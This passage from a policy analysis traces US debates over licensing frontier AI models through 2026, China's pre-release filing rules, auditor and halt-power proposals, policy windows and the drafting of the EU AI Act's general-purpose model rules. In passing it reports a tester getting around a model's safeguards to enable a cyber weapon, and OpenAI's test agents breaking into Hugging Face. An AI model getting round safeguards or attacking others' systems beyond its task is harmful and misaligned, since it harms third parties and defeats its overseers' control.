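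Shortening reviews from 90 days to 30 matters in practice even in a voluntary scheme. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who observed that developers had recently released six models in three months. If all six had needed review, officials would have had about six models under review at any time with 90-day reviews, compared with about two with 30-day reviews. Sacks called the change "a game changer", according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), because companies could fit 30 days into their existing preparations without delaying a release.

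### A defeat for regulation, or groundwork for it

*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the order as a victory for those who wanted no regulation. The administration considered licensing, but technology companies resisted and it settled on a voluntary scheme instead. Most large developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release, so the order mainly extended an existing practice to more agencies. CSIS doubts that it will change how developers behave.

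Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same text. It emphasizes that the order's central design, classified government review of frontier models, remained in place after the ceremony was cancelled. The order does not address what happens to a company that declines to take part, which leaves agencies room to create incentives. Voluntary standards may later become legal requirements or conditions for government contracts. Dean Ball, another former White House adviser, opposed the order for this reason and saw in it the infrastructure of a licensing regime.

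CSIS is right that companies have no obligations to the government under the order, but the evidence better supports Arnold & Porter's reading of what the government will be able to do. A licensing regime needs a definition of the models it covers, people who can test them, and a secure way to access them before release. The order sets out to create all of these. It does not create a duty to apply, grounds for refusal or a penalty, which have been the most politically difficult parts. Outsiders can't easily judge how far the work has progressed. In August, an official told CBS News that the voluntary framework was complete (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but CBS News reported the following month that the White House had still not released it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

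The clause on licensing protects companies less than its supporters implied. It only prevents officials from using that section of the order as their authority for a licence, though Sacks and others read it as a prohibition. It does not restrict officials' powers under other laws, and they used one of those powers ten days after the signing.

### A licence under an old law

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company at once, without a public rulemaking. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it exported or transferred its Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere, even its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not reliably sort users by nationality,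 so it withdrew the models for everyone.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about the reason for the controls. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's position that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that enabled a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic said the tester had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that Commerce lifted the controls on both models at the end of the month, and that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

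The legal basis was uncertain, and a customer with employees in Canada sued. Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on rules against helping the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. But when a foreign user sends a prompt to a model in an American data centre, the model's weights stay there. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether the company has "exported" anything by replying. Mayer Brown notes that industry has relied on three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, for the view that remote access is generally not an export. It also points to a pending bill that would give Commerce the power it appears to have assumed.

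This was a binding licence requirement, in force for about 18 days, but licensing as a general duty on developers remained dormant. Unlike the licensing that Altman and the senators had proposed, the requirement applied to one company and restricted foreign access rather than domestic release. No general rule set out which other models needed permission.

### Which explanations fit the sequence

The change of government in January 2025 does little to explain why licensing stayed dormant. It had already been dormant for 20 months under Biden, who was willing to regulate AI by executive order. Trump's return ended compute reporting, but there was no licensing rule for him to revoke. The FDA comparison and the licence letter both came after he took office, even though he had promised to deregulate.

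Industry opposition explains the lack of licensing better in 2026 than in 2023. OpenAI asked for licensing when the idea was new, and Congress still did not act. Other companies were less keen, as IBM's testimony shows, so the industry was never united. In May 2026, the calls to Trump probably delayed the signing of the order and helped shorten the review period. But mandatory vetting had disappeared from the draft before those calls. Earlier lobbying may have helped remove it, since CSIS reports that the tech industry objected to Hassett's idea, but so did other parts of the White House.

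Many critics of licensing suspected that it would protect incumbents. A large company can absorb the cost of an application and a long wait more easily than a new competitor can, and Altman's early support made the suspicion plausible. But Altman's reversal in 2025 and the calls by Zuckerberg and Musk against even a voluntary scheme are hard to explain if established companies expected to gain. Advocates can partly answer the critics by pointing to the compute threshold, which exempts any company that cannot afford an enormous training run, and to the Blumenthal–Hawley conflict-of-interest rules. Neither measure helps a competitor that has just become large enough to need its first licence.

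The James Madison Institute, a think tank that prefers voluntary testing, also warns that officials with coercive authority could hold frontier models "hostage for political concessions". The June letter strengthened this objection, because the Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic and, according to Rozenshtein, the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Anthropic replied that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". On this view, the letter is a reason to pass a licensing law, because officials can improvise controls without one.

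Trump objected in May on the grounds of competition with China, as Altman had a year earlier. A compulsory review could delay a company by weeks, giving a Chinese competitor time to catch up. But concern about China has also supported controls. The 2023 framework proposed restricting the transfer of advanced models to China, and fear of Chinese military intelligence was part of the legal case for the June licence. Trump dropped his objection once the review period was 60 days shorter. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that a predictable review could help adoption, because businesses may hesitate to use the newest models if they cannot tell how risky they are. They also expect a government that rejects careful rules now to write worse ones in a panic after an attack. The events of June fit that prediction fairly well.

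An agreed standard is missing throughout the legislative record. The 2023 framework required a testing programme but did not define a passing result, and the 2025 bill left that definition to a later plan. Under the 2026 order, the NSA determines only which models are powerful enough to review. Advocates can reply that regulators often begin with procedures and develop standards from experience. In 1938 Congress required American drug companies to show that new medicines were safe, and in 1962 it also required them to show that the medicines worked. This is a fair answer in principle, but legislators would still have to vote for a power to refuse licences without knowing when officials would use it. Commerce had no published standard in June either. The lack of a standard therefore makes a licensing law hard to pass, but it does not prevent officials from using powers they already have.

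The best-supported explanation is that licensing needed a new statute. Biden could demand reports under the Defense Production Act, but he had no equally clear power to make developers wait for permission. The need for a new agency probably does not explain the delay on its own, because the 2025 bill gave the work to the Department of Energy, which already had supercomputers and experience with classified research, and the bill still stalled. After three years without a law, officials imposed a licence requirement in an afternoon once they thought an existing law would do. One contested letter is thin evidence, and the government was also unusually alarmed that month, but the difference in speed is large.

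### Licensing and reporting on the same four tests

The criteria of survival show where the two proposals differed.

| Criterion | Compute reporting, October 2023 | Licensing, 2023 to spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical feasibility | Developers can calculate the figure in advance; outsiders cannot easily check it. Pass, with a gap | The same threshold can define who applies, but nobody has agreed what result earns a refusal. Fail |
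| Acceptable values | The company still decides what to train and release. Pass | The government decides. Some members of both parties accept this; others see prior restraint or favouritism. Contested |
| Tolerable cost | A few hundred hours a year for each company. Clear pass | Delay to every covered release, plus an expert staff for the agency. Uncertain, and much higher |
| Receptive decision-makers | One willing president with an existing legal power. Pass, while he held office | A few senators and, briefly, some White House officials; no majority in Congress. Fail |

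The failures reinforced each other. Without a standard, nobody could estimate how long a review would take, so nobody could show that the burden was tolerable. Licensing also needed the agreement of far more people than reporting did, because congressional committees, both chambers and the president could each stop it.

Political values were not a fixed obstacle to AI regulation. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the American right urged Trump to require testing of advanced models. Suspicion of large technology companies had made a coercive proposal acceptable to people who usually dislike regulation.

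### What China approves

China adopted a form of prior approval in the same summer that the US Senate was discussing one. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023. It and six other agencies issued the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in July, and the rules took effect on 15 August.

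Article 17 of the 2023 measures applies to services offered to the public in mainland China that have "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for social mobilization. Regulators interpret this broadly enough to include general chatbots. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The assessment came from a 2018 regulation on online services that could influence public opinion, and the filing system came from a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms. The 2023 measures extended these duties to a new kind of service, and the agency that would receive the paperwork already existed.

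China's regulator clears individual services for release to the public. It does not license companies or approve the training of models. The measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a developer can train a very large model, use it internally and study it without clearance under these rules. An app that only calls an already cleared model goes through a lighter registration with the local authorities.

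Legally this is a filing, which is weaker than a licence, but in practice companies wait for it before releasing a service to the public. Baidu had offered its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users since March 2023 and opened it to the general public only on 31 August, when the first group of services was cleared. The regulator counted 302 completed filings by the end of 2024.

Chinese officials also had an easier standard to write. Under a technical document of February 2024, providers must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers that assessors sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer. The first risk listed is content that violates "core socialist values". Counting forbidden answers is much easier than measuring whether a model would help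 someone build a weapon or would evade its developer's control, the dangers that American proposals were meant to address. Even so, the document appeared half a year after the measures came into force, and the regulator had already started clearing services without a published pass mark. Commerce later imposed its licence without one too.

The Chinese case supports the view that existing instruments and agencies make prior approval much easier to adopt, but it cannot isolate their effect, because China also had a leadership that wanted control over public information and no independent legislature to persuade. The case also weakens the simplest argument about competition, that any prior approval would give China the lead, because Chinese companies already need prior approval themselves. However, the Chinese requirement does not cover training, so an American licence for training could cause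 delays that Chinese developers do not have.

### Licensing the auditors, and a power to halt

Some later proposals keep part of licensing without making every developer wait for permission. One approach is to license the organizations that check developers. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2021 paper on government monitoring, proposed this with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield in 2019. Under their plan, governments would license private regulators, require companies to choose one, and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients fail to meet government-set outcomes. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a similar system for frontier developers, in which federally accredited organizations would work inside the companies and call in government enforcers when safety practices fall short. According to a summary by the consultancy EY, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act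 of 2026 would require outside audits of frontier developers.

Relying on auditors requires a smaller agency, and no official has to approve each release. But the missing standard is still a problem, since somebody must decide what makes an auditor competent and what the auditor should look for. An auditor that depends on a developer's fees also has a reason to be lenient, even if the contract does not tie payment to the result.

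Licensing requires a developer to satisfy the government before releasing a model, so an undecided case keeps the model off the market. A power to halt models shifts the burden of proof to the government, and a model stays available until the government makes its case. Two proposals for such a power are dormant. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on one in September 2026. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the other, Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026, which would let a federal judge suspend a model at the Commerce Department's request, but only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

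If the government had to prove imminent danger to a judge before it could block a model, most releases would go ahead without delay, which removes much of the objection about cost and competition. But the government may not be able to prove the danger until people are already using the model. A late order can still cut off access to a model that runs on its developer's own servers. If the developer has published the weights, anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model despite the order.

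## Events and elections that open a policy window

Officials in Washington took up licensing in the months after ChatGPT appeared and again in the weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Evidence that such events opened a policy window has to come from before any proposal was adopted. People usually identify windows afterwards, from the laws that passed during them, and then they cannot test whether windows help laws pass. On the evidence from before adoption, the midterm elections of November 2026 opened a window most clearly. Three earlier AI events drew officials' attention, but there is little sign that officials thought they could lose their seats over those events.

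### How to tell that a window is open

To identify a problem window, an observer needs both a worsening indicator or focusing event and a sign that policymakers thought the problem threatened their re-election. Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *From policy theory to application*, suggest looking for that sign in speeches, memoirs and interviews, preferably ones given at the time.

One example is Gerhard Schröder, the German chancellor who promised to cut unemployment to a specific number but addressed the issue only about half a year before the next election. Remarks by Peter Hartz, who led the commission that designed the reforms, make it plausible that Schröder expected to lose if he did nothing.

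A political window is easier to observe, because seats in a parliament can be counted and a change of minister is public. A shift in the national mood is harder to establish. Polls help, but they do not show what politicians believed the mood to be, and a study of the same German reforms found that key figures had misjudged it. In this account, interest groups do not open windows, since they mostly try to block or amend what is already on the agenda.

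The framework predicts that a policy window makes agenda change more likely. New bills are hard to use as evidence that a window opened, because a wave of bills is partly the agenda change itself. Analysts should also look for windows that opened without leading to change. Zahariadis did this for British Rail, which the government privatized in 1993, by comparing four political windows and two problem windows between 1974 and 1992.

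The test gives these results for four events. Each duration is approximate and runs from the event to the last clear sign that officials were still responding to it.

| Event | What officials reacted to | Kind of window | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | A new product that anyone could try | Problem window, with no visible threat to re-election | About two years |
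| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws | Problem window, mainly inside the White House | Up to three months |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | A real break-in by an AI company's agents | Problem window, shortly before an election | At least four months |
| US midterm elections, November 2026 | New majorities in both chambers of Congress | Political window | Still open in December 2026 |

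### Three events that drew attention to AI

Herweg and colleagues also list personal experience as a kind of focusing event. The release of ChatGPT fits better here, since it injured nobody and worsened no indicator, but any legislator could use the chatbot. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, recalls that organizations worried about frontier AI saw a window opening and worked hard to use it. Senators held hearings, and European legislators began to argue about general-purpose models. Leicht describes plenty of public and political attention but no politician who feared losing an election over AI. By December 2024, he thought the first episode of frontier AI regulation was ending.

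Mythos also alarmed officials because of what it could do, rather than because of a particular harm. Within about a month, Kevin Hassett made his comparison with drug approval. The nearest thing to evidence of electoral pressure is the letter to President Trump from Steve Bannon and others on the American right, calling for compulsory testing. The signatories belonged to Trump's coalition, but a letter from activists is weak evidence that he expected to lose votes. The White House order and the short-lived licence requirement for Anthropic followed in June.

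In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The attack came closer to the textbook case of an event that opens a policy window, with an identifiable victim and a date, and the midterms were less than four months away. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI in September, according to Axios. In mid-November, the law firm Crowell & Moring still expected Congress to concentrate on cybersecurity because of recent breaches involving AI agents (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

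Evidence that the attack frightened candidates is lacking. Their campaigns discussed AI mainly in terms of data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI models run on.

### What voters said in November 2026

Republicans treated data centres as a threat to their re-election before anyone had voted. According to Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, the party's Senate campaign committee warned earlier in the year that the issue was an "anchor" around the neck of Jon Husted, its candidate in Ohio. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promised to make the state the centre of AI development, but then announced that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. Husted and Abbott both lost their elections.

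The elections on 3 November gave Democrats at least a 259–173 majority in the House and a 56–44 majority in the Senate, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. This change in the composition of Congress opened a political window, whatever voters thought about AI. Democrats also gained six governorships and full control of six more state governments. Lau and colleagues think the states may act faster than Congress.

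It is less certain how much voters wanted AI legislation. In an NBC exit poll, 23 percent of voters called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called it a "major" factor, which together make the 56 percent that advocates of regulation quote. But Nazzaro and Frazin say the question was about data centers, while Crowell & Moring say it covered both AI and data centers. With either wording, someone angry about electricity prices and someone afraid of losing control of AI would have given the same answer.

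Voters can call more than one issue crucial. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most crucial issue. In another analysis (2026), CBS News reported that majorities of young voters, Latinos and women called the cost of living crucial, and it interpreted the election as a referendum on Trump. An investment analyst cited in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* thought the election looked more like a referendum on AI, but the exit polls fit CBS News' interpretation better.

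Opposition to data centres was broad. In the NBC poll, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new one in their community. Free Press Journal reports 41 local measures to restrict data centres in ten states, with voters siding against the industry in all but one. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cautions that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from bans to zoning rules and approval requirements. None of this is direct evidence that voters want audits of frontier developers or reports on training runs.

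Politicians may treat an election as a mandate on AI even if it was not one. Lau and colleagues write that voters appear to have given lawmakers such a mandate, and members of both parties are preparing bills on frontier models. Because politicians act on the public mood as they perceive it, a generous reading of an exit poll can help keep a policy window open. The risk for advocates is that legislators trying to address voters' complaints will find a bill on electricity costs more useful than one on model safety.

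*The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (Leicht, 2026) predicted much of this early in the year. Leicht expected a brief window after the midterms, because members of Congress who had been content to wait would want their names on an AI law. He also thought AI would matter to voters as part of other issues, such as jobs, inequality and the environment. He expected the window to close around late 2027, when presidential candidates start to campaign and gain more from keeping the issue alive than from compromising on it. He was less accurate about the months before the midterms, when he expected little policy beyond litigation over an earlier order on state AI laws, but the White House then reacted to Mythos.

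Bills still face obstacles after a policy window opens. Trump remains president, and the new majorities are short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Senate Democrats also lack the 60 votes that most bills need to get past a filibuster. Leicht expected the president to sign whatever Congress agreed on, since a veto could hurt Vice President Vance's chances in 2028, but that forecast has not yet been tested.

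### Was the first window too early?

Leicht argues that the window of 2022 opened before most of the serious harms existed and was too small for advocates' ambitions. They asked governments to regulate models that could assist large cyberattacks, make bioterrorism easier or escape their users' control, when no model could clearly do these things. To justify strict rules, they had to describe frightening futures. Their written work was usually careful about probabilities, but busy officials remembered the scenarios without the caveats. He says some decision-makers became more alarmed about biological weapons than the evidence warranted, and advocates lost credibility when later studies found limited risks from the models of the day.

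Early rules also burden companies with paperwork immediately, while their benefits, such as preventing an attack, come later and may be invisible. Leicht thinks this made opposition easy to organize, and that the opponents who came together during the fight over California's AI safety bill SB 1047 would organize faster the next time.

He wanted advocates to use the first window to build and protect public bodies such as the AI safety institutes, which test models and gain expertise without at first regulating anyone. This part of his argument has held up fairly well. The American institute was restructured with a narrower mission, but its successor was already testing models when the White House wanted a review scheme in 2026. Companies had less reason to fight an agency they were working with voluntarily.

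The case that advocates should have held back is harder to assess, because nobody can observe how strong the opposition would have been in 2026 if they had asked for less in 2023. Later windows did open, with more tangible risks, as Leicht expected. But some of the early work was still useful by then, including the compute threshold that state legislators borrowed from Biden's order. Leicht accepts that his argument is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, because there might be no later window to save credibility for.

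### Should advocates prepare for a crisis?

Many advocates expect a disaster or near-disaster to make their proposals politically possible. The essay *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* defends a version of this view. Friedman, an economist, wrote that in a crisis "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". The essay's examples are the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed the month after the 11 September 2001 attacks, and the 2008 bank rescue, passed three weeks after Lehman Brothers collapsed.

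On this account, congressional staff will meet almost anyone, and many will privately agree with a radical idea. They do not act on it because the system has so many veto points that large changes rarely succeed without a crisis, and they stop listening to people who do not seem to understand this. Advocates should therefore publish predictions and workable proposals, drop pitches that are not good enough, and return with a binder of proposals when the predicted crisis arrives.

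In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm gives two examples of crisis laws that drew on earlier proposals. The terms of the 2008 financial rescue grew largely out of a three-page proposal that the Treasury had written months earlier. A 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents drew on recommendations that a federal commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public. Gabsherm writes that AI advocates who want to be similarly prepared need short proposals that staff have already seen and years of contact with the people who draft laws.

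These examples show that a prepared proposal can shape a law, but they give little evidence of how often this happens, because they are all successes and nobody has counted the prepared proposals that went unused. By gabsherm's own account, all three laws came out of relationships within government, which few AI advocates have. The reporting law also took more than a year after the hack to pass, and the government adopted roughly 80 percent of the commission's recommendations over five years, so SolarWinds may have had little to do with many of them. A reader of the Friedman essay also objected that the Trump administration has made many radical changes without a crisis. The multiple streams framework can explain those changes, because a new government opens a political window.

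In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht objects to relying on the right event to come along, though not to preparation. He writes that a model failing a safety test before release makes a good presentation slide, but few near-misses reach national headlines. If people lose work gradually, with fewer new jobs for each group of graduates, there may be no event until it is too late to act. A cyberattack may look like ordinary crime until investigators discover months later that an AI system helped. The first shock to catch the public's attention may also concern something minor, such as a deepfake, after which legislators settle into positions that are hard to change.

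The events of 2026 count against him on some of these points. Mythos was close to a near-miss, and the White House responded within weeks. OpenAI identified its own agents as the probable attackers four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. That speed may be unusual, because OpenAI was running the agents and could examine what they had done. Criminals using a stolen or openly published model would have strong reasons to hide its role in an attack. Officials also responded to several shocks within eight months, which counts against the idea that only the first one matters.

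His warning about the wrong issue has proved more accurate, since the AI question candidates worried about most in 2026 was where to put data centres.

### Why an event may open no window

After an event in which something went wrong, people still have to agree on why. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, limits the term "focusing event" to things that happen at a particular place and time, and suggests that having a definite place and time is enough to remove some of the ambiguity about causes. Some ambiguity remains, however. Leicht points to Covid-19, where serious discussion of a laboratory leak began years after the first deaths, when most people wanted to stop talking about the pandemic. If an epidemic began with a pathogen designed with an AI model's help, investigators might report just as late. Leicht therefore wants policy organizations to invest in tracing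 harms to AI quickly, while people are still paying attention.

A recognized problem can also lack an official responsible for solving it. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House in January, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI. In November, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the panel to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues. Competition among several committees can delay a bill as much as having no committee responsible for it. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen House members from both parties, plans to assess incidents and inform Congress's response, but a caucus cannot send a bill to the floor. The executive branch has lost capacity too. gabsherm notes that the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cyber incidents, was dissolved partway through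 an investigation.

In an autocracy, the leadership may be able to ignore an event. Herweg and colleagues expect officials there, who may be punished for bad news, to report a problem more readily if the government's own policies did not cause it. They also expect more open debate in areas the leader has delegated, because the leader can blame whoever is in charge. An accident with an AI system that the Chinese government had approved might therefore open no visible window, even if it worried officials in private.

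### The Nvidia scandal and a different set of bills

An event can also draw a great deal of attention that goes to other proposals. On 29 October 2026, the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang. Huang ran Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Megaspeed, one of Nvidia's major customers, already faced allegations that it had helped get restricted chips to China. According to Lau and colleagues, Huang acknowledged an affair on 8 November and resigned on 12 November. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied its directors.

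The scandal quickly became a story about export policy. The Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, according to licensing records that a Republican committee chairman released on 19 November. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia said it had since halted deliveries of the H200, the chip at the centre of the dispute. But the records provided feedback on an existing programme, and critics in both parties could use them to argue that the government was failing to police it. Commerce issued an interim rule in mid-November on Chinese developers' use of restricted chips through overseas data centres, and a week later it put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist.

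This episode doesn't fit a strict re-election test well, because most of it happened after the midterms, when House members would not face voters again for two years. It suggests that a threat to re-election makes a problem window more likely but is not essential, especially when members of Congress have a chance to investigate the president.

The scandal favoured proposals that were already written, or "lying around" in Friedman's sense. Members of Congress circulated revised text from existing bills, among them the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, and tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. The updated OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and ban remote access to them. The outgoing Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions. But these bills dealt with who may buy chips, and would not require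 American developers to test models or report incidents.

Work on model safety continued during the same weeks, so there is no clear evidence that the chip bills displaced it. But the chip bills had a faster route to passage. By 1 December, House leaders from both parties supported chip restrictions, which could be added to a major bill. Representative Lori Trahan was still rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports and audits from frontier developers, and her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

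## How rules for general-purpose models entered the EU AI Act

Rules for general-purpose AI models became EU law by a route much like the quick one open to the chip bills in late 2026, when Congress could add them to a bill it was likely to pass anyway. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act left these models out. Member states and the European Parliament added rules for them during the negotiations, and those rules have been binding since August 2025.

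General-purpose models, such as GPT-4, can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. In many EU documents from 2023, these models are called "foundation models".

The Commission proposes EU laws. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the elected Parliament each adopt a position on the proposal. The two then negotiate a common text, with the Commission's help, in meetings called trilogues. Member states take turns holding the Council's presidency for six months each, and the member state holding the presidency writes the Council's compromise drafts.

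### A law about uses

The Commission's draft classified AI systems by their intended use. It treated a system for screening job applicants as high-risk and imposed strict duties on it, but imposed none on a spam filter. The company that sold the screening system had to comply with those duties, while the supplier of the model inside it only had to cooperate "as appropriate". According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the negotiations, the Commission was thinking mostly of models trained for one task, and expected the seller to get any information it needed from the supplier.

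This design works badly for a model with thousands of possible uses. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, says in his slides for a talk that the model suppliers, often large American companies, would likely have had no duties. Their European customers would have faced heavy fines for breaking the rules, without knowing enough about the model to comply (Zenner, in *The AI Act and the EU's digital competitiveness*).

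The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, responded to the Commission's public consultation with the *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), dated 4 August, almost 16 months before ChatGPT was released. FLI's Risto Uuk later wrote in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026) that FLI and others had warned that the draft had no way to deal with general-purpose AI. Uuk has an interest in showing that his organization saw the problem early, but the paper's date supports his account. So does a *Literature note on Future of Life*, which records that the paper discussed bias in GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model that often linked Muslims with violence.

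### Excluded by Slovenia, included by France

The Council first responded by making the exclusion explicit. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency added an Article 52a, under which putting a general-purpose system on the market "should not, as such, trigger" any duty. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces the passage. Under the draft, anyone who built such a system into a high-risk product became responsible for all the duties. Uuk calls the draft the earliest hint that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment, though the treatment Slovenia proposed was an exemption.

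FLI argued against the exemption in a May 2022 paper. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute's paper on GPAI* (2022) quotes its argument that the Act should cover these systems by default and that European companies should share responsibility with the systems' creators. FLI also cited ALLAI, an organization for responsible AI, which thought excluding these systems could stifle innovation (Future of Life Institute, 2022).

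On 13 May the French presidency replaced Article 52a with three new articles, set out in the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022). If a general-purpose system might be used for a high-risk purpose, its provider had to meet many of the duties for high-risk systems, including those on risk management, training data, documentation and cybersecurity. The provider also had to give downstream companies the information they needed to comply.

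The French presidency limited the new duties by exempting small and medium-sized companies and by letting any provider avoid the duties if its instructions ruled out high-risk uses. The provider had to exclude those uses in good faith, and the exclusion did not count if the provider had good reason to expect misuse. Both FLI and the French presidency wrote about sharing responsibility, but their texts appeared less than two weeks apart, too close together to show that one influenced the other.

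Under the Czech presidency, the Council then adopted its negotiating position on 6 December 2022. The position kept the duties in principle but left the details to an implementing act, a secondary rule that the Commission would write later. *Regulating Foundation Models* says this avoided a clash between member states whose views were diverging. Providers could still avoid the duties by excluding high-risk uses.

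OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier.

### Parliament regulates the model itself

By January 2023 ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users. Parliament had moved more slowly than the Council and could still respond because it had not yet settled its position. Outside experts also pressed for wider coverage. More than 50 signatories supported the AI Now Institute's brief *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*.

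Parliament voted on 14 June 2023 for a new Article 28b on foundation models. Developers would have to work with independent experts to identify and reduce the risks their models posed to health, safety, basic rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document any risks they could not remove. Developers of generative models would also have to disclose that content was AI-generated, design the models to avoid producing illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

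Under the Council's text, a model's developer had duties only because a customer might use the model for a high-risk purpose. Parliament's version applied to the model before anyone had built it into a product, so the developer could not avoid the duties by banning certain uses.

### Three governments object

The trilogues began the same day. By October, officials had sketched a tiered compromise. Spain, which then held the presidency, sent it to member states in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Basic transparency rules would apply to all foundation models. "Very capable" models would also need independent audits and regular outside testing by approved parties. A new AI Office would enforce the rules and could suspend a model as a last resort. Negotiators made progress on 24 October, according to Agence Europe's *Despite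 progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament*.

On 10 November, Germany, France and Italy came out strongly against this approach (Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming*), and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting in protest (Silicon UK). In a joint paper, the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead, with no penalties at first (Euractiv, 2023). Developers would publish model cards, short documents that describe a model. The governments argued that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such" (quoted in TechInformed), which was the principle behind the Commission's 2021 draft.

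The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the change of course to pressure from the countries' own AI companies. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, both developing foundation models. The three countries also had nearly half the EU's population, so with one more government they could have blocked the whole Act under the Council's voting rules.

The Commission offered a compromise that kept the levels but weakened the obligations. Spain sent a version to member states on 28 November in another note titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which called them "very limited". A further draft, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), followed on 6 December, the day the final round of talks began. The rules changed a good deal in those seven weeks.

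| | 17 October | 28 November | 6 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold for the stricter duties | No figure yet | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Number of users | 10,000 business users or 45 million end users would bring a system under stricter duties | 10,000 business users would count as a significant market impact | No fixed number |
| Evaluating the model | All models | All models | Only models with systemic risk |
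| Attacking the model to find flaws | Approved outsiders, for the most capable models and widely used systems | No separate duty | Developers of models with systemic risk, who need not use outsiders |
| Independent audits | Regular, for the most capable models | None | None |
| Open-source models | No exemption | Member states asked whether they would accept one | Exempt from most duties unless they pose systemic risk |

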